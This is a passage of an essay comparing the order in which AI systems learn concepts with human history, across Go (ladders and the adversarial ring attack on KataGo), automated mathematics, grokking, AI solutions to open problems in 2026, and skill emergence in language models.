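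Search might also be a cause, because the network would gain little from learning ladders if search could work them out by itself. ELF OpenGo's results count against this, since four times as much search still left mistakes. Long forced sequences are a weak point of this kind of search. If it gives the correct move a 90 percent chance at each step, it has only a 4 percent chance of following a 30-move ladder correctly to the end. Early in training the chance is practically zero. In his slides for *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian describes how slowly the value of a ladder spreads back through training when only one long path is correct. A player who slips loses everything, whether early or late in the ladder, so the program can learn from either game that it is better not to start.

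A better version of the idea that ladders are unnecessary is that a program can evidently play well for a long time despite being bad at them. Tian says that ELF OpenGo never solved the problem and stays strong by choosing moves that avoid it. Self-play allows this because the opponent is equally bad at ladders and rarely exploits the weakness. Human professionals could exploit it, and some of the sudden drops in ELF OpenGo's evaluations during its games against them came from weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals still lost every game.

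Ladders, like life-and-death problems, have easy cases that a network could build on. In life and death, it can start with three stones in a corner and work up to larger groups. One wrong move ruins a ladder, but a ladder that starts close to the edge takes only a few moves. If Facebook AI Research is right that the program learns ladders one length at a time, it builds on these short ones. Sorting the 100 test positions by length and finding when the program learned each group would show whether that is true, but the published error curve combines them all.

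Avoidance is the best supported of these explanations because it accounts for both the late learning and the remaining mistakes. Avoidance and the difficulty of searching long sequences probably reinforce each other. The role of the filters is still unclear.

### Groups that close into a ring

Ladders are a known weakness of Go programs, and some programs work around it. KataGo, for example, gets information about ladders from hand-written code. In 2022, researchers found another weakness that players and programmers had missed for years.

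Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. It first won by making KataGo pass too early, which a simple added rule prevented completely. When the researchers trained it again against the corrected version, it found a more serious weakness.

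The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring at many points, but for most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. Often it detects the danger only one move before it loses the entire ring.

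The attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 36 of 50 games. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

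People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and a co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won more than 90 percent of the games. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two other strong programs.

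Beginners learn to count liberties the same way whatever shape a group has, so they don't learn a special concept of rings. KataGo must have something close to this concept of liberties to play so well, but it fails when a group forms a ring. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. The network's activations were similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th.

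A probe for "this group is safe" would probably miss this weakness in KataGo, because rings almost never occur in the ordinary games researchers would use to fit and test the probe.

### How far the repairs have worked

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Playing without search, a May 2023 version of KataGo beat the original attacker in 94 percent of games, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the attacker won again after further training against the repaired program.

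In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two repairs of their own. For the first repair, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, trained from scratch by self-play, to see whether small filters caused the weakness. The table shows how often a newly trained ring attack beat each program. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the project.

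| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer, no repair | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that none of the repairs stopped attackers from winning. It doesn't show that KataGo got worse between December 2023 and May 2024, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The repairs did make attacks harder, and defending against any one fixed attack turned out to be easy. One attacker, trained separately against the nine-round program, won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another attacker found a trick against the December 2023 version of KataGo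 that didn't involve rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The successful ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and every version about equally easy to defend against, but the repaired networks treated them as new problems. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples where that feature decides the game.

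Because the transformer also lost, convolution cannot be a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which the program meets only an opponent with the same weaknesses. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. This closely resembles the best explanation for why programs learn ladders late, and it makes convolutional filters a less likely cause of that delay too, though a ladder depends on distance in a way that a ring may not.

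Reports from 2026 suggest that players still think the weakness can be exploited. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. His account matches the history of the ring attack, in which a very weak program first beat the strong ones and people then copied it. He doesn't specify a version, so this is poor evidence about the newest KataGo.

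In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best humans. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, after choosing a large corner sequence to leave KataGo less room to catch up, as described in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by playing good Go, whereas Pelrine had beaten an unrepaired KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, using a strategy that loses to amateurs.

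## Mathematics: rediscovered concepts and newly solved problems

The order in which people found concepts is better documented in mathematics than in any game. Nobody knows when Go players first understood ladders, for example. But Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, contains a proof that there are infinitely many primes, Christian Goldbach sent his conjecture about sums of primes to Leonhard Euler in 1742, and Georg Cantor began set theory in the 1870s. Evidence about machines is harder to find, because very few programs have had to form mathematical concepts for themselves.

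### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

The best-known attempt to rediscover mathematical concepts by computer, and one of the oldest, is AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford and described in his 1976 doctoral thesis. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, lists and operations on them, and about 250 rules of thumb for exploring them and making new ones. It started with no concept of number and couldn't prove anything. It kept a list of possible tasks ranked by how promising they looked. It carried out the top one, and its rules added new tasks to the list.

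AM arrived at the concept of number after comparing random pairs of lists and finding that they were almost never equal. One of its rules is to loosen a test that hardly anything passes, and one looser version checks only whether two lists have the same length. Another rule is to find a standard form for lists, so that two lists pass the test exactly when their standard forms are identical. Replacing every item with the same mark produces such a form. The list (cat, dog, owl) becomes (T, T, T), which is the number three in tally marks.

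Operations on lists become arithmetic when applied only to tallies. Pooling two tallies is addition, and replacing each mark in one tally with a copy of the other is multiplication. Running multiplication backwards gives divisors. A rule about extreme cases then led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. The same rule led it to numbers with unusually many divisors, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915. From examples, AM conjectured that every number has only one factorisation into primes, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. By Lenat's own count, about 25 of the 185 or so concepts AM created were clear successes, 100 were acceptable and 60 were worthless.

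AM reached numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture in the same order people did, but each of these concepts depends on the one before, so no other order was possible. AM started with sets, which people reached last. The rank correlation between AM's order and the historical one is 0 for all five concepts and 1 if we leave out sets. We can't learn much about AM from either figure, because Lenat chose the starting point and the prerequisites fixed the rest.

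### How much the rules and the language supplied

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's account of AM with the details he had published about its rules. They found that the two did not match well, and that some of the most impressive steps depended on rules too specific to count as general advice. The obvious example is the step from lists to numbers. It used a rule that looks for standard forms, which is useful in many parts of mathematics, but somebody who already knew about numbers wrote the rule and attached it to the right concept.

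In the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and made many new concepts by changing that code slightly. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal looks roughly like this:

equal(x, y) = both lists are empty, or [first(x) = first(y) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))].

If we delete the condition first(x) = first(y), the definition checks only that both lists run out at the same time, which makes it a test for equal length. So AM could take the decisive step toward numbers by deleting one condition from a definition it started with. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, and a small change to a short Lisp program often produces something a mathematician would recognise. As AM built new concepts on top of old ones, its definitions grew longer, and random changes to them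 less often produced anything useful. Lenat and Brown thought this explained why the program eventually stopped making discoveries.

I think a search that makes small changes to short definitions will find concepts roughly in order of how briefly its language can express them. This is a hypothesis about order, but people designed the language long after they had learned to count.

Later programs had the same difficulty, as much with what counts as interesting as with language. Simon Colton's HR, a program from the late 1990s, formed the concept of a number whose count of divisors is itself one of its divisors. Nine qualifies because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by three. Colton called such numbers refactorable, then learned that two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990. Euclid knew enough to define them, but hardly anyone had a reason to look for them. If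 a program found the concept early, its departure from the historical order would therefore reflect a difference in taste rather than the concept's difficulty.

### Learning what is worth proving

The closest mathematical counterpart to self-play is Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues introduced in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Minimo receives the axioms of one subject, such as logic, arithmetic or group theory. Its language model starts with random weights and trains on no human text. The model proposes statements, which a filter keeps grammatical, and guides a search for proofs. Training rewards it for proposing statements that it can prove, but only with difficulty, so it has to propose harder ones as it improves. Poesia and colleagues found that it also became better at proving theorems from human sources that it had not trained on.

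Some of the objections to AM don't apply to Minimo, since nobody wrote rules to steer it toward primes. But its arithmetic axioms already contain zero, the successor function and addition, and it proposes statements without inventing definitions. It could therefore show the order in which theorems are found, but not whether numbers come before sets. Difficulty is also a crude measure of interest, since a long and pointless identity may be hard to prove.

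*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, returned to concept formation. In its environment, a program can define a concept, make a conjecture or attempt a proof. A language model writes short programs that score which concepts deserve more work, and an evolutionary process keeps the better scorers. These beat hand-written measures of interest in elementary number theory and finite fields. But the language model was trained on human mathematics, so human taste still influences the system through the scoring instead of the rules. If such a system finds primes early, we can't tell whether the cause is mathematics itself or the model's training data.

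### A network that adds by turning circles

A much smaller system avoids both problems. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. When the researchers examined the trained network, they found that it used sines and cosines to do the addition.

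The method treats each number as an angle. With p numbers, choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/p, so that a becomes the angle wa. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Two standard identities then give the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score proportional to

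cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is highest when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which happens exactly when c is the right answer. Taking the remainder needs no separate step because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the angles are about 257 and 206 degrees. They add up to 463 degrees, or 103 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 2.

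| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, a single value of k barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one, which scores only 0.0015 less. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in detail used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close on some circles is far off on others.

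People added by counting for thousands of years before anyone had trigonometric identities or Fourier analysis. Ptolemy's tables of chords, from the second century, rest on a version of the addition identities, and Joseph Fourier presented his theory of breaking functions into waves in 1807. So the network adds using mathematics that people developed long after addition. That doesn't mean it learned Fourier analysis before addition, because it has only a handful of circles with 113 points each and no general concept of a sine. The method is also less foreign than it sounds, because people add with remainders when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

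The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them, but its answers to unseen sums stayed poor until roughly 10,000. Nanda and colleagues showed that the circular method was growing throughout this gap, and that the sudden improvement came as the network discarded what it had memorised. Using test accuracy to date the method's emergence would therefore put it thousands of passes too late.

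Training runs also differ, much as AlphaZero's did in the Ruy Lopez. Different random starts lead to different values of k. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that changes in network design can produce another circular algorithm, which uses the average of the two points instead of the sum of their angles. Some large language models add in a related way. The problem seems to determine that networks use a circle, but not which values of k or which algorithm they use.

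### Which open problems fell first

The systems that solved famous problems in 2026 had trained on human mathematics, so they provide little evidence of what a machine would find from scratch. But their results can be used to test whether AI solved open problems in an order that people would have predicted, since people have long lists of these problems, with dates and opinions about difficulty.

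Most of the evidence comes from 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related problems (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 major problems. It classes 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions and says another 27 percent settle special cases. A result on the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of primes, followed on 20 November.

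In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, a measure of human attention, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The problems with the most attention did not take the longest to solve, even though they should have if people had already solved the easy ones.

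OpenAI's release supports the same conclusion. Leech and colleagues count 90 of its results among the 500 most important open problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking that language models produced by comparing problems in pairs. That is 18 percent of the list. If all 500 were among the 4,000 problems that the model attempted, it succeeded on only about 8 percent of the rest. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the company knows which problems the model tried or how often it retried the famous ones. Attention from mathematicians may also help directly, because a problem that hundreds of people have worked on comes with partial results and techniques that a model trained on the literature can use.

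Over a longer period, obscure problems did come first. Many of AI's early successes were on questions by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2026). The move from minor Erdős questions to the Riemann hypothesis within about a year resembles an order of difficulty, but a simpler explanation is that the models got better and people gave them bigger problems.

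Age predicts very little, at least for the best-known cases.

| Problem | Posed | Announcement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November |
| Hadwiger's conjecture on colouring networks (false) | 1943 | 6 October |
| Can five colours keep points one unit apart different across the whole plane? (no) | 1950 | 6 October |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October |
| Unitary synthesis problem in quantum computing | 2007 | 6 October |

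Four of the five have the same date, which the company chose, so there is almost nothing to correlate. The manuscripts' own dates also cluster, and the papers on Unique Games, integer multiplication and computation with little memory are all dated 23 September.

Expert forecasts did no better. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls his predictions for the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it might take another 10 to 20 years. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought of one result related to the Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list, but not the Whitehead conjecture, an exception nobody seems to have predicted.

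Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, account for a minority of AI's successes. They make up 21 percent of OpenAI's results by Leech and colleagues' count. djbinder found that they make up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter for human results over the past decade.

A proper test would need a list of problems fixed in advance, equal computing time for each, and a record of the failures. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses older lists, such as David Hilbert's and Ben Green's, as a crude measure of progress, which at least stops anyone from choosing the problems afterwards. Computing time would be a good measure of how hard a problem is for the machine, but Leech and colleagues give only an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Chance also plays a part. According to Xie, the proof of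 the Unique Games Conjecture began as a step toward a different problem that someone had given the model.

The order in which AI solved these problems is not the order in which it learned concepts. A network can solve a hundred problems without any change to its weights, using concepts it learned before the first one. To find the order of learning, researchers would have to give the same problems to successive checkpoints of one model, as McGrath and colleagues did with chess positions. No laboratory has published such a comparison for these problems.

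### What the proofs are made of

The proofs themselves are more informative about concepts, because one can ask whether each uses familiar ideas, a new combination of familiar ideas, or new ideas.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles that resemble modular addition. Each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint fixes the difference between two variables. If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve, because a solver can guess one value and use the constraints to work out the rest. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard (as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method) to tell a puzzle in which 99 percent of the constraints can hold from one in which no more than 1 percent can.

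Proofs of this kind encode the answer to a hard problem as a large table and then test the table at random. A correct table should nearly always pass, and a fake one should nearly always fail. The tests add noise, which must very rarely change a correct answer but still disrupt the linear patterns that could let a fake table pass. OpenAI's proof meets both requirements with a function C that reads an answer from a longer string of bits x. In Xie's summary, the noise a changes the answer C(x) with only a tiny probability, yet every large enough family of linear tests detects the noise at least one time in eight. A linear C could not meet both requirements. It would satisfy C(x + a) = C(x) + C(a), so the noise would change the answer whenever C(a) was not zero. Because C would itself supply a family of linear tests, this would happen at least one time in eight. The model therefore had to build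 a nonlinear function, which it did recursively.

Much of the rest of the proof relies on known work. The new function allows a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra to apply unchanged, and the proof also uses older results by Johan Håstad and others. Human experts were getting closer too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and hurried to publish a milestone of their own. But the central device surprised people who know the field. In messages that Aaronson reproduces in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, called it a "completely new bizarre code" and "alien craziness". She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. If she is right, the strange code is one route among several, and its strangeness is due more to how this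 model searched than to the problem itself.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Such an operator is roughly an infinite matrix acting on infinite lists of numbers. In finite dimensions the answer is yes, because a matrix over the complex numbers always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number.

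OpenAI's October release answers a related question by constructing an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace, meaning a subspace that every operator commuting with the original one maps into itself. Any counterexample to the invariant subspace problem would also have this property, but not every operator with the property is a counterexample. The proof assigns a whole number to each point of a system that moves its points without changing the measure of any region. If a hyperinvariant subspace existed, the number would have to fall at every step for almost every point. But the movement leaves the overall distribution of the numbers unchanged, which would be impossible if almost all of them had fallen. Xie rates the construction as new. Its last step is a standard kind of argument in ergodic theory, the study of such systems, but its use here is surprising.

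The discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a list of n numbers into waves, is connected to the circles in the small addition network. Computing it directly takes about n² steps. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about n log n steps, and many people thought that was the limit. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's October result lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, that would save less than one step in a trillion even if the constant factors were the same, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the new method soon.

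Published comments on the Fourier result mostly concern its speed, and Xie's survey doesn't include it. The survey does cover a related result on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and a 13-page proof lowers the bound on ω from 2.371 to 2.25. The proof combines old tools in a new way, using the Fourier transform with methods that Volker Strassen and others developed. It follows a template from another 2026 paper, which it doesn't cite, and gives no usable algorithm.

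That seems to be common in the release. Xie examined 38 of the 372 problem groups and found that the solutions often applied an established theorem in a setting where nobody had used it before. To show that a group studied since the 1960s lacks a property called amenability, for example, the model used a 1983 theorem about maps that never nearly fix a point. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, appears in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Xie also found new devices, but no new foundational theory.

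These ratings are provisional because Claude Fable 5.1 made the initial assessments, the literature searches were incomplete, and Xie chose the problems for their fame. Still, Lenat and Brown's point about AM applies on a larger scale. A system that has learned mathematics from human papers starts with human definitions and builds even its strangest constructions from them, so mathematicians who find a construction difficult may still have the concepts needed to follow it.

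### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians can now check a proof by computer without understanding it. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as four pages of announcement plus 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Reading those lines at one per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. According to The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026), many AI proofs are too big for people to digest.

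Twenty-five Fields Medal winners had objected in September, before most of these results appeared. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress in understanding, because anyone who solved it almost certainly had a new insight, which other people then discussed and simplified until it could go into a textbook. If a company can produce the solution without that process, the solution no longer shows that understanding has advanced.

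Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians accepted symbolic calculation, then computer-assisted proofs, and then the classification of finite simple groups, whose thousands of pages no individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The precedent is fair, but the people who classified the groups each understood their own part, while there may be no part of an AI proof that anyone understands at first.

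Lance Fortnow's experience partly supports both positions. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he recalls that in 1985 his adviser gave him Håstad's handwritten proof of the switching lemma, a result about simple circuits. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He understood the lemma only years later, after helping to write a different proof. So a person can verify a human proof without understanding it, and can still come to understand the result later by continuing to work on it.

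Some of that work has begun. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, but a model could gather the main claims about its noise test from different parts of the text for her. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the whole proof and got one. Aaronson argues that people who understood the ideas in all 372 results would find new uses for them. Xie offers an early example, in which a lemma from one of OpenAI's proofs about circuits with three layers also gives a lower bound for circuits of any fixed depth. AI systems helped extract the lemma and review the mathematics, so the example is stronger evidence that the ideas can be reused than that a person has understood them.

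Nicholas Williams writes in the Proofs and Prompts collection that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. The 2026 systems mostly worked on questions that people had already chosen. AM had to choose its own questions, although it worked with tallies and produced 60 worthless concepts.

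## Language models: the order in which skills appear in training

Researchers have tested language models at successive points in training on material much easier than famous open problems. Liu and colleagues tracked nine language models on 91 small tasks during training. A group at Stanford compared the order in which three models learn school mathematics with the order in which American schools teach it. Any agreement with the human order may come from the human text these models were trained on rather than from the subject.

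### An implicit curriculum

Developers mostly shuffle a language model's training text rather than arranging it from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues' implicit curriculum hypothesis proposes that models still learn skills in a stable order, that different models share this order, and that models learn combined skills after the simpler skills they consist of.

The nine models have between 410 million and 13 billion weights and come from four families whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. The researchers took about 20 checkpoints from each model, covering at most the first trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. When the checkpoints span the full trillion, neighbouring ones are about 50 billion tokens apart. As a result, many skills get the same date.

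Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 chain simple ones. The model sees a few worked examples and must then give the exact answer. In the main analysis, a skill counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80 percent. The skills emerged in roughly the following order.

| Skill, from early to late | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | Repeat "gTpigTHK" |
| String operations | Turn "b" into "B" |
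| Fact extraction and pronouns | Find in a sentence how many apples John gave away |
| Logic | Decide whether a conclusion follows from an if-then rule |
| World knowledge | Name the capital of Afghanistan |
| Multistep arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, multiply by 4 |

This is only an outline. Elsewhere in the paper, the simplest pronoun tasks appear at the very start, together with copying.

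Nobody has measured when people learn these 91 skills, so the study compares models only with each other. Parts of the order look unlike a child's. The models learned to change a letter to upper case before they learned to turn "child" into "children", whereas children use plurals years before they can read. The tasks exaggerate the difference, though, because a model may write correct plurals in ordinary sentences long before it can produce them on demand from a list of examples.

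### Forty-five pairs from nine models

The main result is a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between the orders in which skills appear in different models, over 45 pairs of models. The paper lists only nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B. Leaving that model out raises the mean only to 0.82, so the slip doesn't matter.

An appendix compares four definitions of "learned", this time with nine models and 36 pairs.

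| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Mean rho | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Requiring three checkpoints in a row is a useful precaution. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guessed at random would score above 80 percent on one of these tasks about 2 percent of the time at a given checkpoint. Over 20 checkpoints, it would do so at least once in about a third of runs, if its guesses varied independently.

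Weak models may not be the only reason for the drop under relative thresholds, because fixed thresholds can inflate the correlation. The researchers put all the tasks a model never learns in a tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks will seem to have learned in similar orders. If two models never learned the same 30 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 61 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still average 0.69. With 12 shared failures, it would average 0.34.

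The models probably share at least 12 failures, because 12 of the combined tasks end with writing a word backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero. Shared failures would also explain why model size seems to matter more than family, since small models probably fail at the same tasks. The smallest OLMo-2 model, with a billion weights, has a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion Pythia model but only 0.72 with the largest OLMo-2 model. The 0.81 therefore combines agreement about which skills are not learned with agreement about the order of the rest, and the second part could be much weaker. Recalculating it with only the tasks that both models learned would measure the agreement about order separately.

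### Do parts come before wholes?

The hypothesis also predicts that a combined task won't emerge before its parts. That held in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report, or 71 percent. (They don't explain why there are 76 cases when there are 38 combined tasks.)

The backwards-writing tasks also inflate this figure, since a model can't learn a task too early if it never learns it. If their share of the cases matches their share of the tasks, they account for 24 of the 54 successes. Without them, the prediction succeeds in 30 of 52 cases, or 58 percent. In a random order without ties, a task with two parts would come after both of them a third of the time, so the prediction still does better than chance, but it has many exceptions.

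Some exceptions may come from the design of the tests. In all three cases where a combined skill appeared before both of its parts, one part was naming a first letter. In the example given for the simple version of that task, the model has to name the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combined versions start from a single word, so the simple version may have been the harder test.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) offers evidence against this orderly picture. It reports a basic mismatch between how models learn and how people would want them to combine skills. The mismatch persists in modern language models, and neither greater size nor written step-by-step reasoning removes it.

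Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations carry information about the order in which skills appear. For each task, they averaged the activations at the point where the model begins a correct answer. Without using a combined task's own learning curve, they predicted the whole curve from those of tasks with similar averages. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model.

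Most of this success depended on comparisons with other combined tasks. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the typical error grew by 13.5 percentage points, although the squared correlation hardly fell for some models and rose for two. So the researchers could predict the shape of a curve from simple tasks alone, but not its height, which determines when a skill passes a threshold. The method also needs a model that already gets some answers right, so it is better suited to explaining a finished training run than to warning of a skill that no model has yet.

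### The school curriculum as a yardstick

The Common Core, a curriculum that 41 American states have adopted, sets an order for school mathematics by listing what pupils should master in each grade. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) turned 44 of the curriculum's 229 standards for kindergarten through eighth grade into a test. The easiest standard is comparing two numbers between 1 and 10, and the hardest include solving pairs of simultaneous equations.

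For each standard, a program generated problems in symbols and worked out the answers. GPT-4 then wrote a story around each problem. Because it sometimes got the story wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 translate the story back into symbols and kept it only if the answer was still the same. They checked 245 stories by hand and found 30 bad ones, 25 of which this method had caught. The finished test has 4,900 new problems, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

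The first version of the study followed one model, Pythia 12B, through training. For the later version, *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra and colleagues added Amber and OLMo-2 7B. They found that models develop skills in an order that correlates with the curriculum. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes this order in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) as simple arithmetic first and algebra later. But Mishra and colleagues give no rank correlation for the training order, and accuracy improves gradually, so the point at which a skill counts as learned would depend heavily on the accuracy threshold.

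The results for finished models allow a rough calculation. These are average scores over more than 20 models.

| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

Models tend to score higher on material from lower school grades, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This compares the curriculum with how hard the material is for fully trained models, which isn't quite the order of learning. Still, a skill that most fully trained models lack can hardly have appeared early in training.

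Sixth grade is an exception to the pattern, probably because of fractions. Three of the seven fifth-grade standards in the test cover fraction arithmetic, while none of the four sixth-grade standards is specifically about fractions. Across the training checkpoints, all three models also learned to calculate with decimals earlier and faster than with fractions, and some fraction skills never developed. Mishra and colleagues point out that 0.28 + 0.45 looks very much like 28 + 45, whereas 7/3 + 2/5 requires finding a common denominator first. The way models split numbers into tokens may also make decimals look more like whole numbers.

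The language in word problems also complicates the comparison with human learning. Among second-grade skills, Pythia did better at adding up to four two-digit numbers than at solving word problems with easier arithmetic. Schools teach both in the same year, so a comparison by grade would miss the difference.

A standard can also count as learned while the skill is still fragile. Mishra and colleagues followed many problems with a second question that changed a number or added a fact. Models got better at these follow-ups during training, but the gap between their performance on the original problems and on the follow-ups tended to grow. The researchers suspect the gap grew because the models were by then solving harder problems, whose follow-ups are harder too.

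### A curriculum is not a history

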